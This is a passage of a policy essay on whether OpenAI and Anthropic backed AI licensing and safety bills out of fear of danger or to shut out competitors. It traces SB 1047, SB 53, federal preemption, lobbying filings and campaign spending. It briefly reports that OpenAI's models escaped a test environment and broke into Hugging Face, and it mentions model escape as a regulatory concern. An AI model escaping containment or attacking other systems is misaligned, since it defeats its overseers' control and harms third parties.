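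It is hard to see how any licence with duties after release could treat open and closed developers equally. This unequal treatment is the clearest example of an effect that does not depend on motive, since a regulator who cared only about biological weapons might write the same condition as one who wanted to protect OpenAI.

### What the GDPR did to competition

There is no frontier licence whose effect on competition anyone can measure, but economists have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a large European law on personal data that also placed new duties on technology companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined what happened after it took effect in May 2018 in "Privacy and Market Concentration" (2023).

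A study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recorded which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%.

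Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. If ten suppliers each have a tenth of the market, the total is 0.10. It would rise by 17%, to 0.117, if one supplier grew to about 22% of the market and the others shrank equally. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the rise in the study.

This supports the view that a rule can help large companies without anyone intending it, since the GDPR was meant to protect privacy. But the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The study is also most convincing about the sudden change in the first week, because many other things could have affected what websites used over several months.

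Unlike the licence Altman proposed, the GDPR does not require companies to get permission before they start trading, and it applied to small suppliers, which his threshold would have exempted. The immediate cause of the concentration was websites' choice of which suppliers to drop, rather than the fixed costs described above. Websites may have thought that a well-known company was less likely to get them into trouble. Something similar could happen with AI if banks or hospitals decided that only the largest developers were safe to buy from, even if small ones had a licence or did not need one. The study is good evidence that this kind of concentration can happen, but its 17% figure cannot be used to predict the effect of AI licensing.

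### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments could not enforce a licence, because training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. They also say that a licence would leave a few companies in control. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can stop unlicensed developers, it seems that those developers should compete with the licensed companies.

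Both claims could be true of different people. A start-up with an office, investors and customers would obey the law, while a criminal group or a foreign developer might not. Licensing would then remove some honest competitors and leave the people it was meant to stop. But the remaining companies would have less power than Howard feared, because foreign models would still compete with theirs wherever customers could get them. He also estimated that a rich company could train a frontier model for around $100 million at 2023 prices, which many large businesses could afford. His argument is stronger evidence that licensing could shut out start-ups than that it would leave only a few companies.

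Enforcement is more practical at the frontier than Howard suggested. He imagined volunteers around the world training a large model on their gaming computers, and concluded that an effective rule would require surveillance of personal machines. Ball, who also opposes a central regulator, observes that a small number of firms build frontier systems, which makes them fairly easy for authorities to identify. A licence that covered only those firms could work for a while without surveillance of personal computers.

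### Who else could use a licensing agency

Ball thinks that many industries would try to capture an AI regulator, not only the AI companies that critics usually worry about. AI threatens the work of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and their trade associations are among the most powerful in American politics. A single agency with authority over AI would give them one place to ask for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review anything a model produces in their field. Ball adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and cites Amazon, which grew by finding ways around existing competition law.

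If Ball is right, a licensing agency could have hurt OpenAI as well as its challengers. Guha and colleagues cite research in which lobbying by physicians' groups was associated with a greater chance that states would license other health workers. Physicians who favour licensing for those workers may well favour it for chatbots too.

Some critics conclude that AI should have no special laws. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that rules written for one technology tend to entrench established companies and lock in early designs, and that courts can usually manage with general laws on fraud and injury. Relying on general laws avoids the burden of getting permission, but like Hawley's proposal for lawsuits, it mostly takes effect after harm has occurred.

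Ball prefers a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise competing private bodies to certify frontier developers. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. Nobody would need permission to train or release a model, so the scheme would remove the risk of refusal that makes licensing hard on newcomers, but certification would still involve fixed costs. A company that could not afford it could still compete, but without its certified rivals' protection from those lawsuits.

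## How the companies responded when bills were proposed

From 2024 onwards, state legislators wrote bills that set specific duties for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. None of these bills required a licence, but a company that wanted licensing because it feared AI's dangers should still have liked much of a milder safety law. If it instead wanted to burden its rivals, it should have welcomed any law that they would find harder to obey than it would.

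### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*, it covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop and would have required developers to test them for catastrophic risks before deployment. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* adds that developers would have had to take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause a catastrophe, send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, and be able to shut their models down. Each developer would also have written its own plan for managing catastrophic risk and hired an outside auditor, whose recommendations it could ignore.

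SB 1047 was not a licensing bill, because it did not require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer, even before any harm had occurred, but would have had to persuade a judge. The bill therefore demanded much less of OpenAI than the agency Altman had described to the Senate would have.

OpenAI still opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. The company supported "the intent behind some of its provisions" but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that federal agencies had the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. He also thought that a clear federal framework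 would help the United States compete with China.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons but did not say that any particular duty was too strict or too hard to meet. The federal measures Kwon endorsed included President Biden's executive order and a bill to give the new US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress. They did not include a licence, which Altman had requested fifteen months earlier.

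William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI, complained in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it once there was a real bill.

Anthropic, by contrast, had told legislators in July that it would support the bill if they amended it, and they adopted many of the amendments it proposed. On the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, liked the requirement that companies adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, and the clarification that a developer could share liability for foreseeable harm, depending on the quality of its plan. In 2024 Amodei listed stronger liability for catastrophes among the incentives he wanted, though Erick Erickson later faulted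 him for omitting product liability from an essay.

The amendments make it harder to describe Anthropic as the company that welcomed regulation. One of its main objections had been to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to punish or stop a developer before anything had gone wrong. Legislators narrowed this power and dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator. Yet a licence is the strongest form of pre-harm enforcement, and a year earlier Amodei had told the Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before release.

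Amodei's explanation was that the science was too young for detailed rules. He wrote that a prescriptive framework, like those for aircraft and cars, could make more sense "in as little as 2-3 years". Twenty-two months later he proposed one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. If he had only been making excuses in 2024, he probably would not have kept so close to his timetable, although this doesn't explain why he had already wanted mandatory tests in 2023.

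Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Investors objected that the threshold could shift to cover start-ups and that the shutdown requirement favoured closed models over open ones. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI, said that California should probably pass the bill.

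People outside the industry also opposed SB 1047. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter saying that the bill still had "substantial problems" after the amendments. Opposition to the bill therefore does not by itself show that someone was protecting a business. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and Government Technology reported that he thought it too broad to be effective. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which was much the same kind of threshold Altman had asked for. Newsom also objected to this limit in his veto message, because smaller models might prove as dangerous.

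OpenAI's opposition is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out competitors. Amodei noted that OpenAI already had a safety framework like the one the bill required, while some other companies had none, so the law would have cost OpenAI less than it cost them. If the investors were right about open models, the law would also have hurt Meta most. OpenAI praised the bill's aim but asked for a federal law that Congress had not written, as one would expect from a company that wanted to delay regulation. A company that sincerely preferred federal law might have sent the same letter, so OpenAI's later federal proposals are useful evidence of its motive.

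### The federal turn of 2025

In March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting suggestions for an AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed a partnership in which companies would work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participating companies would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, which means that federal law would displace those rules. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of what he wanted to displace, although Newsom had already vetoed it. He also complained that there were 781 AI-related bills in the states that year.

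OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reported that Google also asked for preemption.

The federal arrangement that OpenAI proposed seven months after its SB 1047 letter contained no binding duty on developers. This weakens the case that the letter was sincere, because a preference for federal law explains why OpenAI did not want California to regulate frontier models, but not why its own federal proposal left out binding duties. Had the government accepted the offer in full, a participating company would have faced no state or federal safety rules for its most powerful models, apart from whatever it volunteered to do.

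Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked about the harm to America if it followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025). In May 2023 he had proposed that an agency license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", which would also have required prior government approval.

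The contrast is real, but the wording of Cruz's question exaggerated it. He asked about a heavy-handed process on the European model, and few witnesses would defend anything described that way. In his introduction, Lima-Strong wrote that Altman had rejected proposals for developers to vet their systems before release, which is an overstatement because the question was about government approval. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said, "No, I think some policy is good." He added that the more he learned about how the world works, the more he feared that policy could go too far. He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense.

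Still, Altman could have told Cruz that a narrow licence for the most dangerous models would be different, a distinction he had made repeatedly in 2023. In 2025 he talked instead about chips, data and the freedom to build products, and said he was nervous about the government setting standards too early. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noticed that he hardly mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times two years before.

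Microsoft's reversal was at least as clear. Its president, Brad Smith, supported the senators' licensing framework in September 2023 but later told Cruz that the country should be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements" because they would slow innovation.

Later that month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times in June. He argued that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly and asked Congress for a national transparency standard, which could then replace state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

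Anthropic and OpenAI both preferred national rules, but Anthropic did not want states to stop regulating AI before those rules existed. Its position exposed it to state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, and put it at odds with an administration that wanted fewer rules. Giving up protection that Congress was considering is better evidence of concern about danger than supporting a future licence is.

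In June 2026 a bipartisan bill revived the idea of a freeze. It proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's offer of March 2025, it would have replaced the state rules with binding duties.

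### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls it a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. Large developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and describe how they protect their models from theft. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

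In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with these duties if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had done both. In 2022 it had likewise proposed an exemption from the EU's AI Act that it expected to qualify for. The European code contains real commitments, so OpenAI would still have had safety duties under its California proposal, but a company could have complied through a voluntary agreement with a federal agency alone.

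In the same letter, OpenAI asked California to spare smaller developers, because "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A company trying to use regulation to keep out competitors would be unlikely to make that argument. But OpenAI gave up little by making it, because sparing small companies would not have added to its own duties.

Government Technology counted Meta and OpenAI among the most vocal opponents of California's SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI's progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that Newsom signed it on 29 September, while the Trump administration and leading Republicans were pressing for a pause on state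 AI laws. Meta afterwards called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Supporting SB 53 cost Anthropic little because, as the company pointed out, the law would formalise practices that it and several other laboratories already followed. A company in that position could want the law out of self-interest. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic spends $20 million a year on safety tests and reports while a rival of the same size spends $5 million. If a law makes the rival spend $20 million too, Anthropic pays nothing extra and its rival loses a $15 million advantage. This would burden other large companies but not start-ups, unlike the barrier that Andreessen and Sacks described. A company that feared careless rivals would want the same law, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't show which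 motive it had. OpenAI opposed the bill, although it could have made much the same calculation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the act while asking for federal legislation. It requires large developers to have safety plans, report incidents and register with the state, but not to get permission. Its main duties begin in January 2027.

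By July 2026 Illinois had advanced similar legislation, SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), described "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common safeguards that can become a national standard. This was a change from March 2025, when he had asked Washington to displace state rules on frontier models. The new position also made some commercial sense, because three similar laws are much easier to follow than three different ones.

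The essayist jeanne-s notes that OpenAI, which supported Illinois legislation imposing new duties, also backed the state's SB 3444 in 2026, a bill to protect AI companies from liability for critical harm. A company could support both bills if it thought that following a safety law should protect it from lawsuits. But limiting liability would leave injured people with less protection, which is hard to present as a response to greater danger. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding a political group that opposed AI regulation.

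### OpenAI's request for mandatory rules

OpenAI went further after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour such as breaking into computers, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements.

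Darren Kimura, the head of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these duties could become a "moat" if they spread to smaller developers, because safety staff and monitoring cost money. He also thought the protections might be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold would spare most start-ups the cost unless California lowered it. The proposal was also closely related to something OpenAI had just done wrong. That makes fear a more plausible motive, but OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible after an embarrassing accident.

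On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI was beginning to speed up AI research and that this "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December and said states should keep passing laws until then. He proposed limiting the federal duties to the "handful" of laboratories building the most capable systems, and said the rules should not become a way to restrict open models.

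The essay also claimed that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which was true only of its recent conduct. Lehane did acknowledge that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now favoured, and said a recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal and reported that critics close to the White House suspected the companies of protecting their dominance. The exemptions for small and open developers make that suspicion less convincing, at least for the rules as Lehane described them.

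He announced support for four California bills that day, including two on independent assessment. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for organisations that assess AI risks, but does not oblige developers to hire them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may carry out the audits the law covers. Neither law requires a licence to build an AI system.

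OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them, after the legislature had already passed them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Its support could hardly have affected either bill, so it is weak evidence of what the company was willing to accept.

OpenAI's federal plan is more revealing. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published in June 2026, OpenAI accepted mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought the document much better than he had expected. But CAISI could not block a model's deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, so a company could still release a model that failed the evaluation. Under the plan Anthropic published eight days later, the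 government could block deployment.

Anthropic's plan became weaker when the company turned it into legislation. By early November it had given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Under the bill, outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it might soon cause a disaster, defined as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

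An aircraft maker must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration before it sells a plane. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release a model unless the government won in court, so the draft is closer to SB 1047 than to a licence. In 2024 Amodei had worried that SB 1047's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred was "a vector for overreach". His draft would give the government a narrower version of that power and would also override some state laws. Perhaps Anthropic judged that Congress would not pass anything stronger. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company compromised or changed its mind, and the same problem arises in judging OpenAI.

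The framework behind the draft covers a developer of the largest models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a rich newcomer with no sales, to which SB 53's fuller duties would not apply. It could also slow down a challenger, though a company with a $1 billion research budget could probably afford the reviews.

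### Which explanation fits each bill

The table gives the explanation that best fits each response, though few of the responses rule out the others.

| Bill or proposal | What it demanded | Companies' positions | Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Safety plan, audits, ability to shut models down, reasonable care | OpenAI opposed it; Google and Meta raised concerns; Anthropic sought amendments, then gave qualified approval | Newsom vetoed it | OpenAI: putting off present rules. Anthropic: fear of the danger, weakly |
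| Limits on state AI laws (2025) | Ten-year moratorium in Congress; OpenAI's separate plan offered preemption for voluntary cooperation | OpenAI and Google sought preemption; Anthropic opposed the moratorium | Senate removed the moratorium, 99 to 1 | OpenAI: putting off present rules. Anthropic: fear of the danger |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports | OpenAI and Meta opposed it; Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked to strengthen it in 2026 | Law | OpenAI: putting off rules in 2025, fear or reputation in 2026. Anthropic: fear or raising large rivals' costs |
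| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | RAISE: safety plans, incident reports, registration; SB 315: similar safeguards | OpenAI supported both; Anthropic welcomed RAISE | RAISE became law; Illinois had advanced SB 315 by July 2026 | None clearly, because uniform rules suit a large company whatever its motive |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Criteria for assessors, register of auditors | OpenAI endorsed both after they had passed | Law | None, because support cost almost nothing |
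| National rules (2026) | OpenAI: compulsory tests without power to block; Anthropic: outside reviews, with blocking through a court | Each promoted its own plan | No federal law by 1 December 2026 | Fear of the danger, with terms both companies could live with |

None of these responses mainly supports the view that the companies wanted to keep out competitors. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI opposed safety bills that would have exempted most start-ups and applied to its largest rivals. The theory could still be right about May 2023, when OpenAI was less established and cheap open models had just alarmed people at Google, but its supporters would have to explain why OpenAI stopped wanting to keep competitors out so soon afterwards.

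### Innocent explanations of OpenAI's reversals

OpenAI moved away from mandatory rules between 2023 and 2025, then back towards them in 2026. Each change has reasonable explanations, but most of them fit only part of the company's record.

One possible explanation is the change of administration. Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Cruz was plainly hostile to licensing. Even Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style prior approval. Altman would have gained little by defending an idea that nobody in the room supported. The change of president may explain his tone in May 2025, but it doesn't fully explain the company's positions, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Biden was still president and asked for mandatory rules in 2026 while Trump was in office.

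Competition with China is a better explanation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Lehane described as at best on a par with several American models. He took it as a sign that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". A licence that delays American models by six months matters much less if America leads by two years than if it leads by three months. Someone who wanted licensing in 2023 could therefore have honestly changed his mind. But by September 2026, with the race still going on, Lehane was writing that strong safeguards were "not a concession against innovation". Either OpenAI had decided that the danger now outweighed the race, or it had used the argument about China partly because it was convenient.

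OpenAI's dislike of differing state laws was probably sincere, because following many different rules is expensive and does not always make anyone safer. That dislike explains much of the SB 1047 letter and the later enthusiasm for similar laws in several states. But Cruz had asked Altman about a national process, and OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, which was meant to set the same rules for all member states. jeanne-s makes the same objection.

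Growing danger could explain the move back towards regulation. In 2023 Altman said licences were for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. By August 2026 OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and OpenAI had warned that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. By the reasoning of 2023, it was close to time for a licence. OpenAI asked for binding rules, and Lehane wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for an agency that had to approve models in advance. If OpenAI had meant what it said in 2023, it should at least have explained why a licence was no longer the right remedy.

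OpenAI also had less flattering reasons to change course in 2026. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, it had an embarrassing incident to answer for, and Congress was drafting rules whether or not the company took part. Any of these could lead a company to help write a law it would once have resisted.

### What became of licensing

By 1 December 2026, no American law required a licence to train or release a frontier model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish information and submit reports, and New York also requires them to register. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework had not become law, and most newer proposals would let the government intervene against a dangerous model without having to approve every model.

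Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. It would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

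The closest thing to the licence proposed in 2023 came from politicians on the left. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would pause some advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose authorisation companies would need to develop or distribute advanced models. Wilkins (2026) explained in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department could adjust the threshold as the technology advanced. The bill was still in committee in November.

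That permit is much closer to what Altman described in 2023 than OpenAI's own 2026 proposals are. But the bill would also permanently ban superintelligence and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some offenders, so a company could oppose it and still sincerely favour licences.

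## What lobbying records and studies of influence show

OpenAI had not reported any federal lobbying when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. It began lobbying that November, according to Legis1. The records therefore don't show what OpenAI was doing in private at the time of the request. They are more useful for the following three years, when OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their presence in Washington and people connected with the two companies funded opposing sides in elections.

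### What a lobbying report contains

According to *AI Lobby Expands*, organisations that discuss specific laws or regulations with federal officials or their staff must file quarterly reports. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, is typical. It gives a single spending figure, $890,000, and names four lobbyists. It gives only brief descriptions of the topics they discussed, such as "artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". It also records that they contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Departments of Commerce and Labor.

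OpenAI named no bill in that report, although companies often do. The form has no space for the position a company took, which officials it met and when, or any money it gave to think tanks. It also covers only federal lobbying, so it excludes whatever OpenAI spent in California fighting SB 1047 and SB 53. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a topic in a filing does not show whether the company supported or opposed a measure, and that the spending does not show whether any decision changed.

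### How much the companies spent

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Larger companies, for scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 | Microsoft: at least $8 million |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 | Microsoft: at least $8 million |
| 2025 | $2.99 million | Less than $3.53 million | Meta: $26.29 million; Google's parent, Alphabet: $13.10 million; Microsoft: $9.36 million |
| January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | $3.53 million | Meta: $7.1 million in the first three months alone; Google: about $6.5 million; Microsoft: about $5 million |
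| July to September 2026 | $1.53 million | $2.11 million | Meta: $5.9 million |

The 2023 and 2024 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and the 2025 figures for the larger companies come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives the totals for the first half of 2026, except Meta's. The third-quarter figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and Meta's come from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Microsoft's minimum for the early years is based on UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, which reports that the company has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021.

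Anthropic's figure for 2025 is only an upper limit, based on Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which reported that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. OpenAI's figure for 2025 is the sum of four quarterly amounts in Ithildin, an online dossier. Those amounts need checking because the dossier is anonymous, but their sum agrees with a separate tally of just under $3 million by the campaign group Issue One, which Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* describes.

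The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, puts OpenAI's lobbying spending in 2023 at $380,000 instead of $260,000. It mentions that OpenAI had hired outside lobbying firms, and it probably included payments to them. Ithildin lists $260,000 in OpenAI's own report for the last quarter of 2023 and counts outside firms separately, so the firms would have received about $120,000. But the Center does not explain its method, and it cannot have added outside firms to OpenAI's total for all of 2024, because its figure for that year, $1.13 million, is lower than OpenAI's own total. The $260,000 figure is safer for comparisons because it comes from the same kind of report as the later figures.

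Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in each of the first three quarters of 2026. It spent $1.6 million to OpenAI's $1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.97 million to $1.2 million in the second (Quartz (2026)). Anthropic had also spent slightly more than OpenAI in 2023. UA.News reports that Anthropic's largest quarter in 2025 came to just over $1 million. OpenAI's largest that year was $920,000, so Anthropic must have been ahead in at least one quarter of 2025 as well.

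Anthropic's rising lobbying spending cannot be attributed to its support for AI regulation alone. In early 2026 the company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Axios found that military procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable-use policy were among the topics Anthropic raised with lawmakers that quarter. The spending total does not show how much of the money went on safety rules.

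The same problem makes Meta hard to compare with OpenAI. Meta spent almost nine times as much in 2025, but it also lobbies on privacy, encryption and children's safety online. Fortune (2026) reported that 11 technology companies together spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about 13% of that. They are small spenders for the industry, but a company may need fewer lobbyists if senators want to meet its chief executive.

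Other organisations have lobbied on AI in growing numbers too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 1,332 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. These counts depend heavily on the method. The newer figures imply a 66% rise between 2022 and 2023, whereas an earlier Public Citizen count, which Wei and colleagues cite, showed a 120% rise. In the earlier count, industry had hired 85% of the AI lobbyists in 2023.

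### Whether any filing names a licensing proposal

None of the filings described here names a licensing proposal. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills that an outside firm mentioned in its filings for OpenAI. Their titles suggest they concerned AI research and accountability, deceptive AI in elections, a national research programme and risk management in federal agencies. In 2024, OpenAI also supported a bill to set up a government centre for AI research.

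Anthropic's report for the third quarter of 2026 was more specific than most. According to UA.News, it listed a children's safety bill, an export controls bill and a bill to make data-centre developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. "Oversight" is the closest of these to licensing, but the term could mean anything from an agency that can block a model to a federal law that displaces state rules.

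This is only weak evidence that the companies did not lobby for licences. Hawley and Blumenthal's framework was an outline, so lobbyists had no bill to name, and a conversation about licensing could appear in a filing simply as "artificial intelligence". Still, if the companies had lobbied hard for licensing after 2023, one might expect some trace of it among the bills and topics they listed.

OpenAI's interest in antitrust protection bears more directly on the charge of capture. Competition law can make rivals wary of sharing information, even about a dangerous capability one of them has found. A narrow exemption would make such sharing easier, but a broad one could also help the leading companies agree on how fast to develop new models, which is close to the cartel that The American Conservative accused Amodei of seeking. The filing mentions only information sharing, which suggests a narrow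 exemption, but the actual scope would depend on the wording.

### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI, including Andreessen's firm, a16z. By April 2026 it had a $100 million fund to support candidates friendly to AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). A rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future and supports stricter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money.

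Anthropic gave much more. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported two gifts of $20 million each to Public First Action, the second in late July 2026. That is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year, so lobbying reports omit most of its political spending.

Accounts differ on what the money was for. Earle calls Public First Action a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which instead describes Anthropic's money as going to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that it not pay for election activity. Yet Earle reports that Public First Action passed $3 million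 to a committee supporting a candidate in New York. Both accounts could be right if that $3 million came from other donors. Even then, the condition would limit election spending less than it seems to, because a group that receives $40 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on elections.

Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Spending for and against him reached $21.3 million, according to Arab 48. Groups affiliated with Anthropic spent about $10 million of that, according to Earle, while Leading the Future attacked him. He lost to Micah Lasher.

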